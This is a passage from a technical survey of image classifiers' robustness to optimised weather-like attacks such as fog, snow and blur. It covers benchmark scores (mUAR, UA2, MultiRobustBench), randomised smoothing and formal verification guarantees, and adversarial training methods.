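| L2 | 85.0 (150) | 83.5 (300) | 79.6 (600) | 72.6 (1,200) | 59.1 (2,400) | 19.9 (4,800) | 66.6 |
| L1 | 84.4 (9,562.5) | 82.7 (19,125) | 76.3 (76,500) | 68.9 (153,000) | 56.4 (306,000) | 36.1 (612,000) | 67.5 |
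| Elastic | 85.9 (0.25) | 83.2 (0.5) | 78.1 (2) | 75.6 (4) | 57.0 (8) | 22.5 (16) | 67.1 |
| JPEG | 85.0 (0.062) | 83.2 (0.125) | 79.3 (0.25) | 72.8 (0.5) | 34.8 (1) | 1.1 (2) | 59.4 |
| Fog | 85.8 (128) | 83.8 (256) | 79.0 (512) | 68.4 (2,048) | 67.9 (4,096) | 64.7 (8,192) | 74.9 |
| Snow | 84.0 (0.0625) | 81.1 (0.125) | 77.7 (0.25) | 65.6 (2) | 59.5 (4) | 41.2 (8) | 68.2 |
| Gabor | 84.0 (6.25) | 79.8 (12.5) | 79.8 (25) | 66.2 (400) | 44.7 (800) | 14.6 (1,600) | 61.5 |

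The matching works well at the four smaller sizes and poorly at the two larger ones, where networks trained on fog stay far more accurate than those trained on L∞ noise. Fog never came near the 25% limit at these sizes, so the upper end of its size range presumably depends on when the images began to confuse people. Networks trained on this fog evidently learn to classify images despite it, which makes the standard ResNet-50's 12% look worse. The same UAR also corresponds to different accuracies under different attacks. For example, a UAR of 50 means a mean accuracy of about 37% for Fog but only 30% for JPEG.

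### Norm-bounded training in the 2020 version

Kang and colleagues adversarially trained 48 models, each on one of the eight attacks in the table, and tested them on all eight. The next table shows some of the models trained on pixel changes. None of these models was trained on any of the six attacks in the mUAR.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | UAR for L∞ | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
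| L∞, ε = 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, ε = 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, ε = 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, ε = 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, ε = 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 40.0 |
| L2, ε = 1,200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| L2, ε = 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, ε = 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

L2 training raised the mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. An L2 bound of 2,400 lets every colour value in a 224 × 224 image change by about 6 levels, or a few values change by much more. Training on both L2 and L∞ took twice the computation and raised the mUAR by only another 0.2 points.

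Raising the L∞ training bound from 8 to 16 improved the UAR for L∞ from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.2 to 37.5. At 32, the UAR for L∞ fell slightly and the mUAR fell to 31.8. Someone who tested only with L∞ noise would have chosen a bound of 16 and missed the drop in robustness to other attacks. OpenAI's blog post likewise reports that strengthening L∞ training first raised and then lowered robustness to L1 attacks.

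Lower accuracy on clean images doesn't explain the fall. The strongest L2 model was less accurate on clean images than the strongest L∞ model (68.3% against 70.8%) but had a much higher mUAR (50.5 against 31.8). Kang and colleagues think that strong L∞ training fits the network too closely to L∞ noise.

Kang and colleagues report that L2 training substantially improved robustness to Snow, Elastic and Gabor, which look nothing like L2 noise, and to every other attack except Fog. Fog may be the exception because it changes the brightness of large areas together, while training on pixel changes mostly teaches a network to ignore fine patterns. The mUAR hides this weakness because it averages Fog with five other attacks. A model with an mUAR of 50.7 could have a fog UAR of only 20 if it averaged 57 on the other five, and a buyer who cared about fog could not tell from the overall score.

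Networks without adversarial training also differed in how well they resisted fog. A ResNet-18 had a fog UAR of 20.3, higher than the larger ResNet-50 (15.8) and ResNeXt-101 (14.1), although both were more accurate on clean images. Training the ResNeXt-101 on about a billion images raised its fog UAR to 26.2, equivalent to a mean accuracy of about 20%. AugMix, a random augmentation method, scored slightly higher.

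### UA2 and the eight core attacks

The 2023 version replaced the mUAR with UA2, short for unforeseen adversarial accuracy. It is the plain average of a model's accuracy under eight core attacks, each at one fixed distortion size:

UA2 = (1/8) · Σ Acc(A, ε_A, f), summed over the eight attacks A

The test still includes Elastic, Snow, JPEG and Gabor. Pixel makes blocks of the image coarser, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, Glitch shifts the colour channels within horizontal bars, and Wood overlays tree rings. Kaufmann and colleagues define low, medium and high distortion sizes and usually report results for the medium size.

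Fog and Blur are among the eleven extra attacks, so UA2 does not include a fog score. The rules also allow developers to tune a defence on optimised fog. To measure a model's performance on held-out fog, a researcher has to run the Fog attack separately and confirm that nobody used it for tuning.

UA2 is simpler than the mUAR because it doesn't require training a network on each attack first, but it doesn't show what score is achievable. A mean accuracy of 28% might be close to the limit for a given set of attacks or far below it. People correctly labelled about 91% of the attacked images, which gives a rough ceiling for human vision but not for a network trained on the attacks.

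The scores of the two versions aren't comparable. An mUAR of 50.7 is a ratio, measured on 100 classes with attacks that aim for a randomly chosen wrong label. UA2 is an accuracy over 1,000 classes, and its attacks can aim for any wrong label, which is easier. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models Kaufmann and colleagues tested. The bounds in brackets are for pixel values between 0 and 1.

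| Model | Clean | Snow | Elastic | JPEG | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 76.1 | 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained (5) | 56.1 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 39.7 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained (8/255) | 54.5 | 15.6 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | 76.1 | 30.2 | 23.8 | 39.0 | 22.3 |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained (4/255) | 76.8 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 52.6 | 25.8 |
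| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3 | 4.0 | 39.1 | 0.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 14.2 | 42.6 | 14.3 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a baseline because it raised ResNet-50's score more than L∞ training did. But almost all of this difference comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, the L2-trained network averages 10.2% and the L∞-trained one 10.4%. They are practically equal on Snow and Elastic, so these results give no reason to prefer L2 training against weather-like attacks.

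Networks with no adversarial training can also score well. ConvNeXt-V2, which differs from the first ConvNeXt in its pretraining and one type of layer, scored higher than it at each of three sizes. At the largest size, ConvNeXt-V2 scored 19.1% and the first ConvNeXt scored 10.6%. But ConvNeXt-V2-large is only 4.0% accurate under Snow, and its overall score comes mostly from attacks such as Elastic and Wood. ConvNeXt-base with L∞ training is the best model in the table against optimised snow.

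### Weak points in the 2023 scores

Kaufmann and colleagues name DINOv2 as the best model on the benchmark, but part of its score may come from an attack that didn't work properly. They attacked it with L∞ pixel noise, first using ordinary PGD and then parts of AutoAttack, a set of stronger pixel attacks that adjust their own step sizes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for comparison.

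| L∞ bound | DINOv2 ViT-large, PGD | DINOv2 ViT-large, AutoAttack | ResNet-50 (L∞-trained), PGD | ResNet-50 (L∞-trained), AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 43.6 |
| 4/255 | 15.3 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 33.8 |
| 8/255 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 23.9 | 18.4 |

AutoAttack, a stronger attack than PGD, lowered the trained ResNet-50's accuracy by a few points but reduced DINOv2's to zero. The PGD results alone were already reason for doubt, because quadrupling the bound halved the ResNet-50's accuracy but hardly changed DINOv2's. This suggests that PGD was getting stuck, rather than that DINOv2 was robust.

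The eight core attacks also use PGD, so DINOv2's 27.7% may be too high as well. AutoAttack works on pixel changes, so it can't simply replace PGD in a snow renderer, and Kaufmann and colleagues don't report a stronger search for the core attacks. PGD did work against ConvNeXt-V2-large, reducing its accuracy under L∞ noise to zero. The adversarially trained ViT-base has the highest score in the table above if DINOv2 is left out.

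The paper also gives two sets of figures for DINOv2. A short summary table gives 27.7% under L∞ noise and a UA2 of 27.2%, while the main results give 15.3% and 27.7%. The main results are more likely to be right, since the eight separate scores there average 27.7% and the AutoAttack comparison repeats the 15.3%. The weakest L2 training and the weakest L∞ training also have identical results, with 69.1% on clean images and a UA2 of 6.4%, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.

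The ranking also depends on UA2's choice to weight its eight attacks equally, which makes Snow count as much as tree rings or coloured polygons. If Snow counted for half and the other seven attacks shared the rest, DINOv2 would fall from 27.7% to 21.9%, behind both ConvNeXt-base, which would rise from 22.3% to 25.7%, and ViT-base, which would rise from 25.8% to 26.4%. Someone choosing a model for snowy roads could reasonably use those weights, though they wouldn't suit someone worried about advertisers getting past an ad blocker.

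### The worst attack instead of the average

Both versions of ImageNet-UA average over attacks, so a model can fail badly on one and still score well. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) also reports the worst result. It covers nine types of attack on CIFAR-10, at 20 strengths each. These include the original flow-field attack of Xiao and colleagues and the Elastic attack, but not fog or snow.

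Tests fall into three groups according to what the defender knows. A defender with full knowledge can train on every test attack, one with partial knowledge knows some of them, and one with no knowledge knows none. All 16 models on the leaderboard fall into the last two groups, and the leaderboard lists the share of test attacks that each model saw in training. That share is small (8.8% for the model with the best average), but the test isn't strictly held-out for models that saw any of the attacks.

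The main score, the competitiveness ratio, resembles the UAR. It divides a model's accuracy under an attack by the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained directly on that attack. The benchmark reports both the mean and the lowest of these ratios over all 180 attacks.

The best mean was 67.76 and the best minimum was 3.30. Since no network can be more than 100% accurate, a ratio of 3.30 means an accuracy of at most 3.3%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Different models achieved these two scores, and the one with the best minimum was much less accurate on clean images than the one with the best mean (72.5% against 88.9%). Warps were generally the hardest attacks to resist, and the best ratio on Elastic was only 38.48.

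A second score, the stability constant, is meant to detect sudden failures. It takes pairs of attacks that are about equally hard, one of which the model trained on, and divides the difference in the model's accuracy by the difference in difficulty. A 20-point difference in accuracy gives 20 if the attacks differ by 1 point in difficulty, but 2,000 if they differ by 0.01 points. The model with the best mean ratio has a constant of 1,901, which may be due more to a near-tie in difficulty between two attacks than to the model itself.

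Kaufmann and colleagues found that larger ConvNeXt-V2 networks did better under every core attack on ImageNet, but among the adversarially trained ResNets that Dai and colleagues compared, the smaller ones generally had higher ratios. Adding a million synthetic training images improved the mean ratio but left the worst ratio about the same.

### Results from 2025

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks that had each been trained on only one kind of pixel change. They used the eight core attacks from ImageNet-UA, L2 and L∞ noise, a recolouring attack and the flow-field attack.

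They also tried adding a penalty for how much a network's output changes under random noise. Their theorem partly explains why this might help. The difference between a model's average loss under two attacks is limited by how far each attack can move the model's output scores, apart from a constant and a sampling error. A defender can reduce this movement for a known attack but can't measure it for one that hasn't been invented yet, so the theorem doesn't guarantee protection against new attacks.

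The table shows accuracy in per cent. The last column counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all twelve attacks.

| Training | Clean | Snow | Elastic | Mean of eight core attacks | All twelve attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 91.1 | 24.6 | 45.1 | 49.6 | 0.1 |
| L2 with noise penalty | 88.3 | 26.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| L∞ | 85.5 | 36.8 | 51.0 | 51.4 | 1.3 |
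| L∞ with noise penalty | 78.0 | 33.4 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 8.4 |

These averages are much higher than those on ImageNet, but CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and the snow bound is much smaller (4 instead of 15). Even so, the networks without the penalty classified hardly any images correctly under every one of the twelve attacks. The L2-trained network was most vulnerable to the flow-field attack, with an accuracy of 0.79%. Its score over all twelve is even lower because it misclassified some of the remaining images under another attack.

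With L∞ training, the penalty raised average accuracy over the twelve attacks from 48.7% to 51.6%, but all of this gain came from the flow-field and recolouring attacks. The average over the eight core attacks fell slightly, and accuracy under Snow fell by 3.4 points. With L2 training, the penalty slightly improved accuracy under Snow. A buyer choosing a model for winter roads would therefore need the separate Snow scores.

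*Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025) fine-tunes networks that already resist familiar attacks so that they also cope with new ones.

### A procedure for a held-out test

The weaknesses of these benchmarks suggest a procedure for testing a defence against weather attacks.

1. Before training, list the test attacks, their distortion sizes and the weight of each in any overall score. Choose separate attacks for tuning. If the test includes optimised fog, decide whether random fog is allowed in training, and state the decision with the results.
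2. Choose the sizes by training a few networks directly on each attack, as Kang and colleagues did, and check that people can still recognise the images. The accuracy of these networks also shows what a good defence could achieve.
3. Tune the attack's step size and number of steps on several different models. *RobustBench*, a leaderboard for defences against pixel noise, warns that researchers have tested new attacks on the same two or three public models so often that some attacks may fit those models too closely. *RobustBench* (2020) therefore collects more than 80 models and invites attacks adapted to each defence.
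4. Attack the finished model directly, using its gradients. Then double the number of steps, restart from new random settings and try a different optimiser. Kang and colleagues got nearly the same results with 50 steps as with 200, which suggests that their search had run long enough.
5. Raise the distortion size well beyond the test range. If accuracy hardly falls, as with DINOv2, the attack has probably failed, and the score shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.
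6. Run each attack with random settings as well. Without this comparison, nobody can tell whether a defence resists the optimisation or has simply become better at seeing through snow.
7. Report clean accuracy and the score for every attack, not only the average. Add the share of images that survive all the attacks, and name the attacks, because adding another one can only lower this share.
8. Train the defence several times from different starting weights. Changing only the attack's random seed, as Kaufmann and colleagues did, measures chance in the attack and not in the training.
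9. Run the final test once. If the result leads to changes in the defence, the attacks have become tuning attacks, and the next version needs new ones.

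## Can the worst case be found for certain?

An attack can prove that a model fails on an image, but not that the model is safe. If optimised snow fools a classifier on 60 of 100 test images, its worst-case accuracy is at most 40%. The true figure may be lower, because the search may have missed snow that would fool the classifier on some of the other 40 images, as PGD missed many of DINOv2's errors under pixel noise.

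A lower bound on worst-case accuracy requires a proof, for each image counted, that no permitted setting changes the label. If a search finds failures on 60 of 100 images and researchers can prove that 30 of the others have none, the worst-case accuracy lies between 30% and 40%. Such proofs are most practical for effects with few settings, such as uniform haze.

### Trying every setting

If a grid has 100 values each for the density and airlight of uniform haze, the model has to classify 100 × 100 = 10,000 versions of every image. At 1,000 versions per second, this takes ten seconds per image, or almost six days for the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. A grid with ten settings and 100 values for each has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ versions of a single image, which would take about three billion years to classify at the same speed.

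A grid can also miss errors between the points it tests, as can a binary search. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) added uniform haze to CIFAR-10 images and looked for the lowest density at which a classifier failed. For a picture of a truck, a binary search put this density at 0.365, but a formal verification tool found that the classifier already mistook the truck for a car at 0.0723. The classifier made the same mistake at 0.1 and 0.15, was right again at 0.18 and 0.2, and mistook the truck for a bird at 0.365. The binary search had tried 0.5, where the classifier failed, and then 0.25, where it succeeded, so it never tried anything lower.

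A grid of 100 densities would have caught this error, but it could still miss one that occurs only between 0.071 and 0.079. Ruling that out requires a limit on how quickly the model's output can change with density, known as a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the correct label leads by 0.2 at every grid point and the points are 0.01 apart, so no density is more than 0.005 from the nearest point. If the lead can change by at most 30 per unit of density, it can shrink by at most 0.15 between points, so the correct label stays ahead. If the limit is 50, the lead could shrink by 0.25, so the grid can't rule out an error.

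### Randomised smoothing

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) obtains guarantees without analysing the network's internals. It turns the classifier into a "smoothed" one, which labels many randomly altered copies of the image and takes a vote. For Gaussian blur, let α be the blur strength, measured as the square of the filter's standard deviation in pixels. The guarantee then takes five steps.

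1. Draw 100,000 random strengths from an exponential distribution with mean m. Blur the image by each of them, classify the results, and take the most common label.
2. Use the count to calculate a lower limit, p, on that label's true share of the vote. This limit has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.
3. Now suppose an attacker has already blurred the image by α. Two Gaussian blurs in a row are the same as one blur with the two strengths added, so a random blur of β turns the original image into one with a blur of α + β. All the attacker has done is shift the random strengths upwards by α.
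4. Limit the damage from this shift. With an exponential distribution, it can multiply the probability of any set of strengths by at most e^(α/m). The other labels had at most 1 − p of the vote, so they now have at most e^(α/m)·(1 − p).
5. If this is less than half, the winning label stays the same. The guarantee therefore holds for every α below m · ln(1 / (2(1 − p))).

Li and colleagues tested this on 500 ImageNet images with blur up to α = 36, a standard deviation of 6 pixels. The table shows the effect of the mean random strength. The second column is calculated from the formula. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a guarantee.

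| Mean strength, m | Share of vote needed (%) | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96 | 63.4 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 98.6 | 59.2 | 51.6 |
| 20 | 91.7 | 53.2 | 48.4 |

Stronger random blur lowers the share of the vote needed for a guarantee, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Even with the best choice of m, accuracy was about 15 points below the 74.4% that an ordinary model reached without an attack.

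Rotations don't add up as neatly as blurs. Rotating an image twice by 15° gives slightly different pixels from rotating it once by 30°, because each rotation averages neighbouring pixels. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the image to a series of angles and, at each one, take a vote over copies with random pixel noise. This guarantees the label against any further pixel change with an L2 norm below

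R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the winner's share of the vote, p_B is an upper limit on the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 1.16. A Lipschitz constant limits how quickly the image itself changes with the angle. If every angle between two grid points gives an image within R of one of them, the guarantee covers the gap. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) deals with another family of warps, which includes the changes in a flat surface's appearance as a camera moves.

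The next table gives results on ImageNet in per cent. The attacks are the stronger of two searches that adapt to the model.

| Effect and range | Certified accuracy | Smoothed model under attack | Ordinary model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, α up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
| Contrast and brightness, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur (α up to 10), shift (up to 10 pixels), contrast and brightness (±20%) | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
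| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Rotation (±30°) and brightness (±20%) | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |

The smoothed model's worst-case accuracy lies between the first two columns of figures. These differ by only a percentage point for blur, but by almost 15 for the combination of four effects, where the proof may be too conservative or the attack too weak. Under rotation, smoothing provided a guarantee but hardly improved accuracy under attack, and the smoothed model was only 46.2% accurate on unaltered images.

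The result for contrast and brightness also covers uniform haze. Li and colleagues write a change in contrast and brightness as (1 + c)·x + b, where x is a pixel's value. Grey or white haze of density δ and brightness A turns x into (1 − δ)·x + δ·A, which has the same form. If c and b each range from −0.4 to 0.4, they include all such haze up to a density of 0.4. The smoothed model's worst-case accuracy under this haze is therefore at least 61.4% on the test images. The guarantee doesn't cover patchy haze or haze that thickens with distance.

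Calculating a guarantee took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image. Smoothing also slows ordinary predictions, because each one needs a vote. This would be a problem for a car that has to process many frames per second.

### Formal verification of haze

Formal verification keeps the original network and calculates limits on its output over a range of settings. In a made-up model, two pixels have brightness 0.2 and 0.6, and the correct label's lead is the second pixel minus the first, minus 0.2. White haze with a density of up to 0.3 raises the first pixel to at most 0.44 and leaves the second at 0.6 or more. Combining these extremes gives a lead of 0.6 − 0.44 − 0.2 = −0.04, so the proof fails.

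But the two extremes can't occur together, because the haze that raises the first pixel to 0.44 also raises the second to 0.72. Bounding each half of the range separately fixes the problem. For densities up to 0.15, the first pixel is at most 0.32 and the second at least 0.6, so the lead is at least 0.08. From 0.15 to 0.3, the limits are 0.44 and 0.66, and the lead is at least 0.02. The lead is positive in both halves, so no density in the range changes the label.

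Splitting takes little computation with one setting. If the proof needs 16 pieces per setting, one setting requires 16 calculations, but ten require 16¹⁰, or about a trillion.

Paterson and colleagues used a verification tool called Marabou to check whether uniform haze could change a network's label. Marabou searches for any haze density, up to a chosen limit, at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If it proves that none exists, the label is safe up to that limit. They ran this check on two small networks for German speed-limit signs and two for CIFAR-10, using 30 images in each case. The sign networks were 82% and 85% accurate on clear images, and the CIFAR-10 networks were right about half the time. They ran ordinary tests on their best sign network, which was 98.8% accurate, but did not formally verify it. They also tested blur and contrast without verifying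 them.

On all 30 sign images, the proofs gave the same limits as the binary search. The limits for haze often differed from those for pixel noise. For one sign, both networks failed at a noise level of 0.002, but one withstood haze up to a density of 0.451 and the other only up to 0.225.

### Formal verification of blur

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, verified a much larger network against blur. They reduce each kind of blur to one setting, z, which runs from 0 for the sharp image to 1 for full blur. For diagonal motion blur with a 3 × 3 kernel, the centre weight is 1 − 2z/3 and two opposite corners have weights of z/3. Each pixel's value then changes linearly with z, so they can add the blur as a layer at the front of the network.

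The largest network was a ResNet-18 with 11.7 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows how many of 50 correctly classified images could be verified for the whole range of z. The columns give the kernel width in pixels.

| Effect | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box blur (equal weights) | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 42 | 30 | 24 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 40 | 26 | 21 | 17 |
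| Motion blur, 90° | 42 | 34 | 21 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 35 | 23 | 19 | 21 |
| Sharpening | 46 | 43 | 40 | 40 |

On each of the remaining images, the tool found a setting that made the network fail, so the upper and lower bounds are equal in these results. With z limited to 0.2, the tool verified at least 45 of the 50 images for every effect at a width of 9. It took about 75 to 300 seconds per image over all the tests on this network, and about two seconds per image on three smaller networks for handwritten digits.

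For comparison, Brückner and Lomuscio used an earlier method that lets every pixel vary independently between the darkest and brightest values in its neighbourhood. With this method, the tool verified none of the images and found a failure on almost all of them. The method allows many more altered images than ordinary blur can produce, since it effectively gives every pixel its own kernel.

Each proof covers one direction and one kernel width, so proofs for 0° and 45° don't cover motion at 20°. At z = 0.5, the image is an equal mix of the sharp and fully blurred versions, whereas a real camera that moved half as far would produce a shorter smear.

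### Extensions to fog and more settings

In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) applied formal verification to fog, night and low sun in the CARLA simulator. They trained small networks to steer a car at 20 mph on a highway and an urban road. For each road, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another on both clear conditions and the three difficult ones.

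At each camera position, they rendered a clear image and a foggy one and blended them at a fog strength s, from 0 for clear to 1 for full fog. They then used CROWN, which calculates limits layer by layer, to bound how far the fog could shift the steering on average along the route. The permitted limit was the shift that would use up the lane's 0.67 metres of spare room if it lasted 1.85 seconds. Each proof took a few minutes on one graphics processor. On the urban road, the proof covered every combination of fog strengths at 133 camera positions. Testing just ten strengths at each position would require 10¹³³ combinations.

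Both highway networks passed the proof for fog and stayed in their lane when driven. On the urban road, the network trained on all conditions also stayed in its lane but failed the proof. The proof allowed the fog to change independently from one position to the next, and the worst such combination exceeded the limit by 18%. The simulated fog was the same along the whole road, so the drive did not include this combination.

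The urban network trained only on clear conditions left its lane in full fog, although the calculated shift there was only 0.69 of the limit. The limit therefore seems to be a poor guide to lane departures on this road, perhaps because a drifting car sees images that the proof doesn't cover. At s = 0.41 the calculated shift was 1.01 times the limit. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the conditions they had tested, but the car failed at full fog, and they haven't yet tested it at intermediate strengths.

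A half-strength blend of the foggy and clear images doesn't exactly match fog of any density either. Suppose full fog lets through 90% of the light from a nearby object and 20% from a distant one. The blend then lets through 95% and 60%. By the scattering formula, the nearby object appears to be in fog of about half the full density, and the distant one in fog of about a third.

Verification gets much harder as more settings vary. In *veriFIRE*, Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026) verified part of an airborne system that detects wildfires with an infrared camera. Its network has only about 92,000 weights. When they varied only the fire's brightness, the tool settled all 2,011 cases in under five minutes each. They then varied four settings by adding the fire's horizontal and vertical position within a pixel and the spread of the sensor's blur. The tool proved 548 cases, found failures in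 212, and ran out of time on the other 1,251 after four hours each. The 548 proofs took more than two hours each on average.

The number of settings can evidently matter more than the number of weights, although *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) states that verification generally works only for networks of modest size. The ResNet-18 is over 100 times larger than the wildfire network, yet its one-setting proofs never ran out of time. However, the two teams used different tools, and the four-setting test also needed a second network to imitate the blur.

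*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* covers a wider set of images by combining general blur kernels with independent pixel noise. It reports many more failures in networks that earlier methods rated as highly robust. The earlier proofs could still be correct, because they covered fewer kinds of change.

### From formulas to real weather

These proofs apply to images that a formula, a renderer or a blend of two images can produce within a stated range. They don't necessarily hold for a different version of the same weather. Ghalan and colleagues first modeled fog with the atmospheric scattering formula, which reproduced their simulator's fog fairly well. But their networks reacted much more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's, so they abandoned the formula.

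They also considered real photographs from ACDC, a collection that pairs each bad-weather scene with a clear view of the same place. Each pair comes from separate drives, so the two photographs differ in viewpoint and content as well as weather. Rain was unsuitable because CARLA draws it partly at random, and a blend between two fixed images can't represent that randomness.

Proofs for full-size object detectors in fog or rain still seem to be missing. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* discusses a statistical guarantee for detectors instead, which needs no formula for the weather. Such a guarantee typically limits the average error on new images, provided they resemble the ones used to set the detector's threshold. The paper takes its weather conditions from DAWN, a collection of real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. This kind of guarantee can therefore apply to real weather,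 but it doesn't rule out failure on any particular image.

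## What does adversarial training on weather and on several attacks achieve?

A proof of robustness can only succeed if the network withstands the weather, and adversarial training is the usual way to build such a network. Training on optimised fog or snow works well against the same effect, but much of the benefit doesn't carry over to other effects. Training on two attacks together has mostly given disappointing results, at least with large distortions. A few newer methods raise the average score over unfamiliar attacks, but they usually reduce accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

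### Training on one weather attack

Kang and colleagues used the same loop for every attack in the 2020 version of ImageNet-UA. For Snow, it works like this.

1. Take a batch of 256 photographs and draw a random wrong label for each. A picture of a lorry might get "teapot".
2. Draw a distortion size at random between 0 and the training bound, ε. If ε is 8, the size might be 3.
3. Render snow and adjust its settings in ten gradient steps to make the network more confident in "teapot", without exceeding size 3. (Elastic gets 30 steps.)
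4. Update the network's weights to make it more confident in "lorry" on the snowy picture. The clean picture plays no part in the update.

In symbols, with y as "lorry" and y′ as "teapot", the attack repeats

δ ← Π[ δ − α · ∇_δ L(f(A(x, δ)), y′) ]

and the network then takes one step of its own,

θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(f(A(x, δ)), y)

where η is the learning rate. Kang and colleagues went through the training images 90 times on a machine with eight graphics processors.

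Training uses random sizes up to the bound ε, so it is milder than training at the full bound. When ε is 8, the average size is 4. A network therefore best withstands snow of a given size when it trains with a bound larger than that size.

Targeting a random label also makes the attack easier to resist. Suppose the network gives "lorry" a score of 3.0, "bus" 2.8 and "teapot" −1.0. An attacker who accepts any mistake has to close a gap of 0.2, while one who wants "teapot" has to close a gap of 4.0.

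The attack also changes during training. According to OpenAI's blog post, an attack allowed to make large distortions uses that full allowance only against a strong defence. The attack therefore tends to distort the pictures more as the network improves. A set of snowy pictures optimised once, before training, wouldn't adapt in this way.

Adversarial training works well against weather effects. At the benchmark's largest perturbation sizes, training on the same effect kept accuracy at 64.7% for fog and 41.2% for snow. Going from the smallest fog size to the largest, a 64-fold increase, lowered accuracy by only 21.1 points. The test attacks also targeted random wrong labels, so an attacker who accepts any mistake would probably lower accuracy further.

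### What carries over to other attacks

Training a network on optimised fog might also make it more robust to snow or noise. The UAR scores reported by Kang and colleagues give some idea of how much. A score of 100 means that a network is as robust to an attack as networks trained on that attack.

Networks trained only on elastic warps of up to 2 pixels scored 37 on L∞ noise, compared with 36 for those trained on warps of up to 4 pixels and 31 for up to 8. A standard network scored 7.3, so training on warps helped against noise. But as with L∞ training, stronger training carried over less well, even though it raised the networks' score on warps from 68 to 91.

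*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) tested five types of attack, in 32 combinations of attack and size, on the same 100 classes of ImageNet. Its main warning is that robustness to warps can carry over poorly to other attacks and sometimes reduces robustness to them.

Across the networks that Kang and colleagues tested, scores on Fog correlated only weakly with scores on Elastic, a warping attack, and both correlated weakly with scores on pixel noise.

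Even these modest benefits may be overstated. Kang and colleagues mention a network trained on L∞ noise that seemed to resist L2 noise, until other researchers attacked it with a million PGD steps and found it much weaker. Kang and colleagues used 200 steps in their own tests. If the problem is common, less robustness carries over than their scores suggest.

A 2022 workshop paper, *Evaluating Worst Case Adversarial Weather Perturbations Robustness*, similarly criticises two common tests of weather-robust training. Random weather doesn't reveal the worst case, and attacks made with the image generator used in training favour the defence. The paper instead compares several training methods on two collections of street scenes, using rain and snow from physics simulators.

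### Training on several attacks at once

If robustness carries over poorly, the obvious remedy is to train on every attack that matters. The attacker may then choose any one of k attacks, each with its own renderer Aᵢ and settings δᵢ, so the perturbation set is the union of their separate sets. There are two simple ways to turn this into a training objective. The average loss gives every attack equal weight,

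(1/k) · Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f(Aᵢ(x, δᵢ)), y)

while the maximum loss uses only the most damaging attack on each image,

maxᵢ max over δᵢ of L(f(Aᵢ(x, δᵢ)), y)

Suppose L∞ noise produces a loss of 0.4 on one photograph, snow 1.1 and a warp 0.7. Training on the average loss, 0.73, takes a third of the update from each attacked image, while training on the maximum loss, 1.1, takes the whole update from the snowy image.

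A change to the network can improve one objective and worsen the other. If a change lowers the losses under noise and the warp by 0.2 each but raises the loss under snow by 0.2, the average falls to 0.67 and the maximum rises to 1.3. Training on the average loss can therefore make a network worse against snow if its losses under the other two attacks fall enough. Training on the maximum loss doesn't allow this trade-off, but if snow is nearly always the worst attack, the network rarely trains on the other two.

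Multi steepest descent, which Maini and colleagues introduced in 2020 for combinations of pixel attacks, chooses among the kinds of attack at each step of the search. It computes one gradient and uses it to try a step of each kind, such as L∞, L2 and L1, each within its own limit. It keeps the step that gives the highest loss and continues from there. For example, if the three steps give losses of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.58, it keeps the L2 step, but the next step might be an L1 step.

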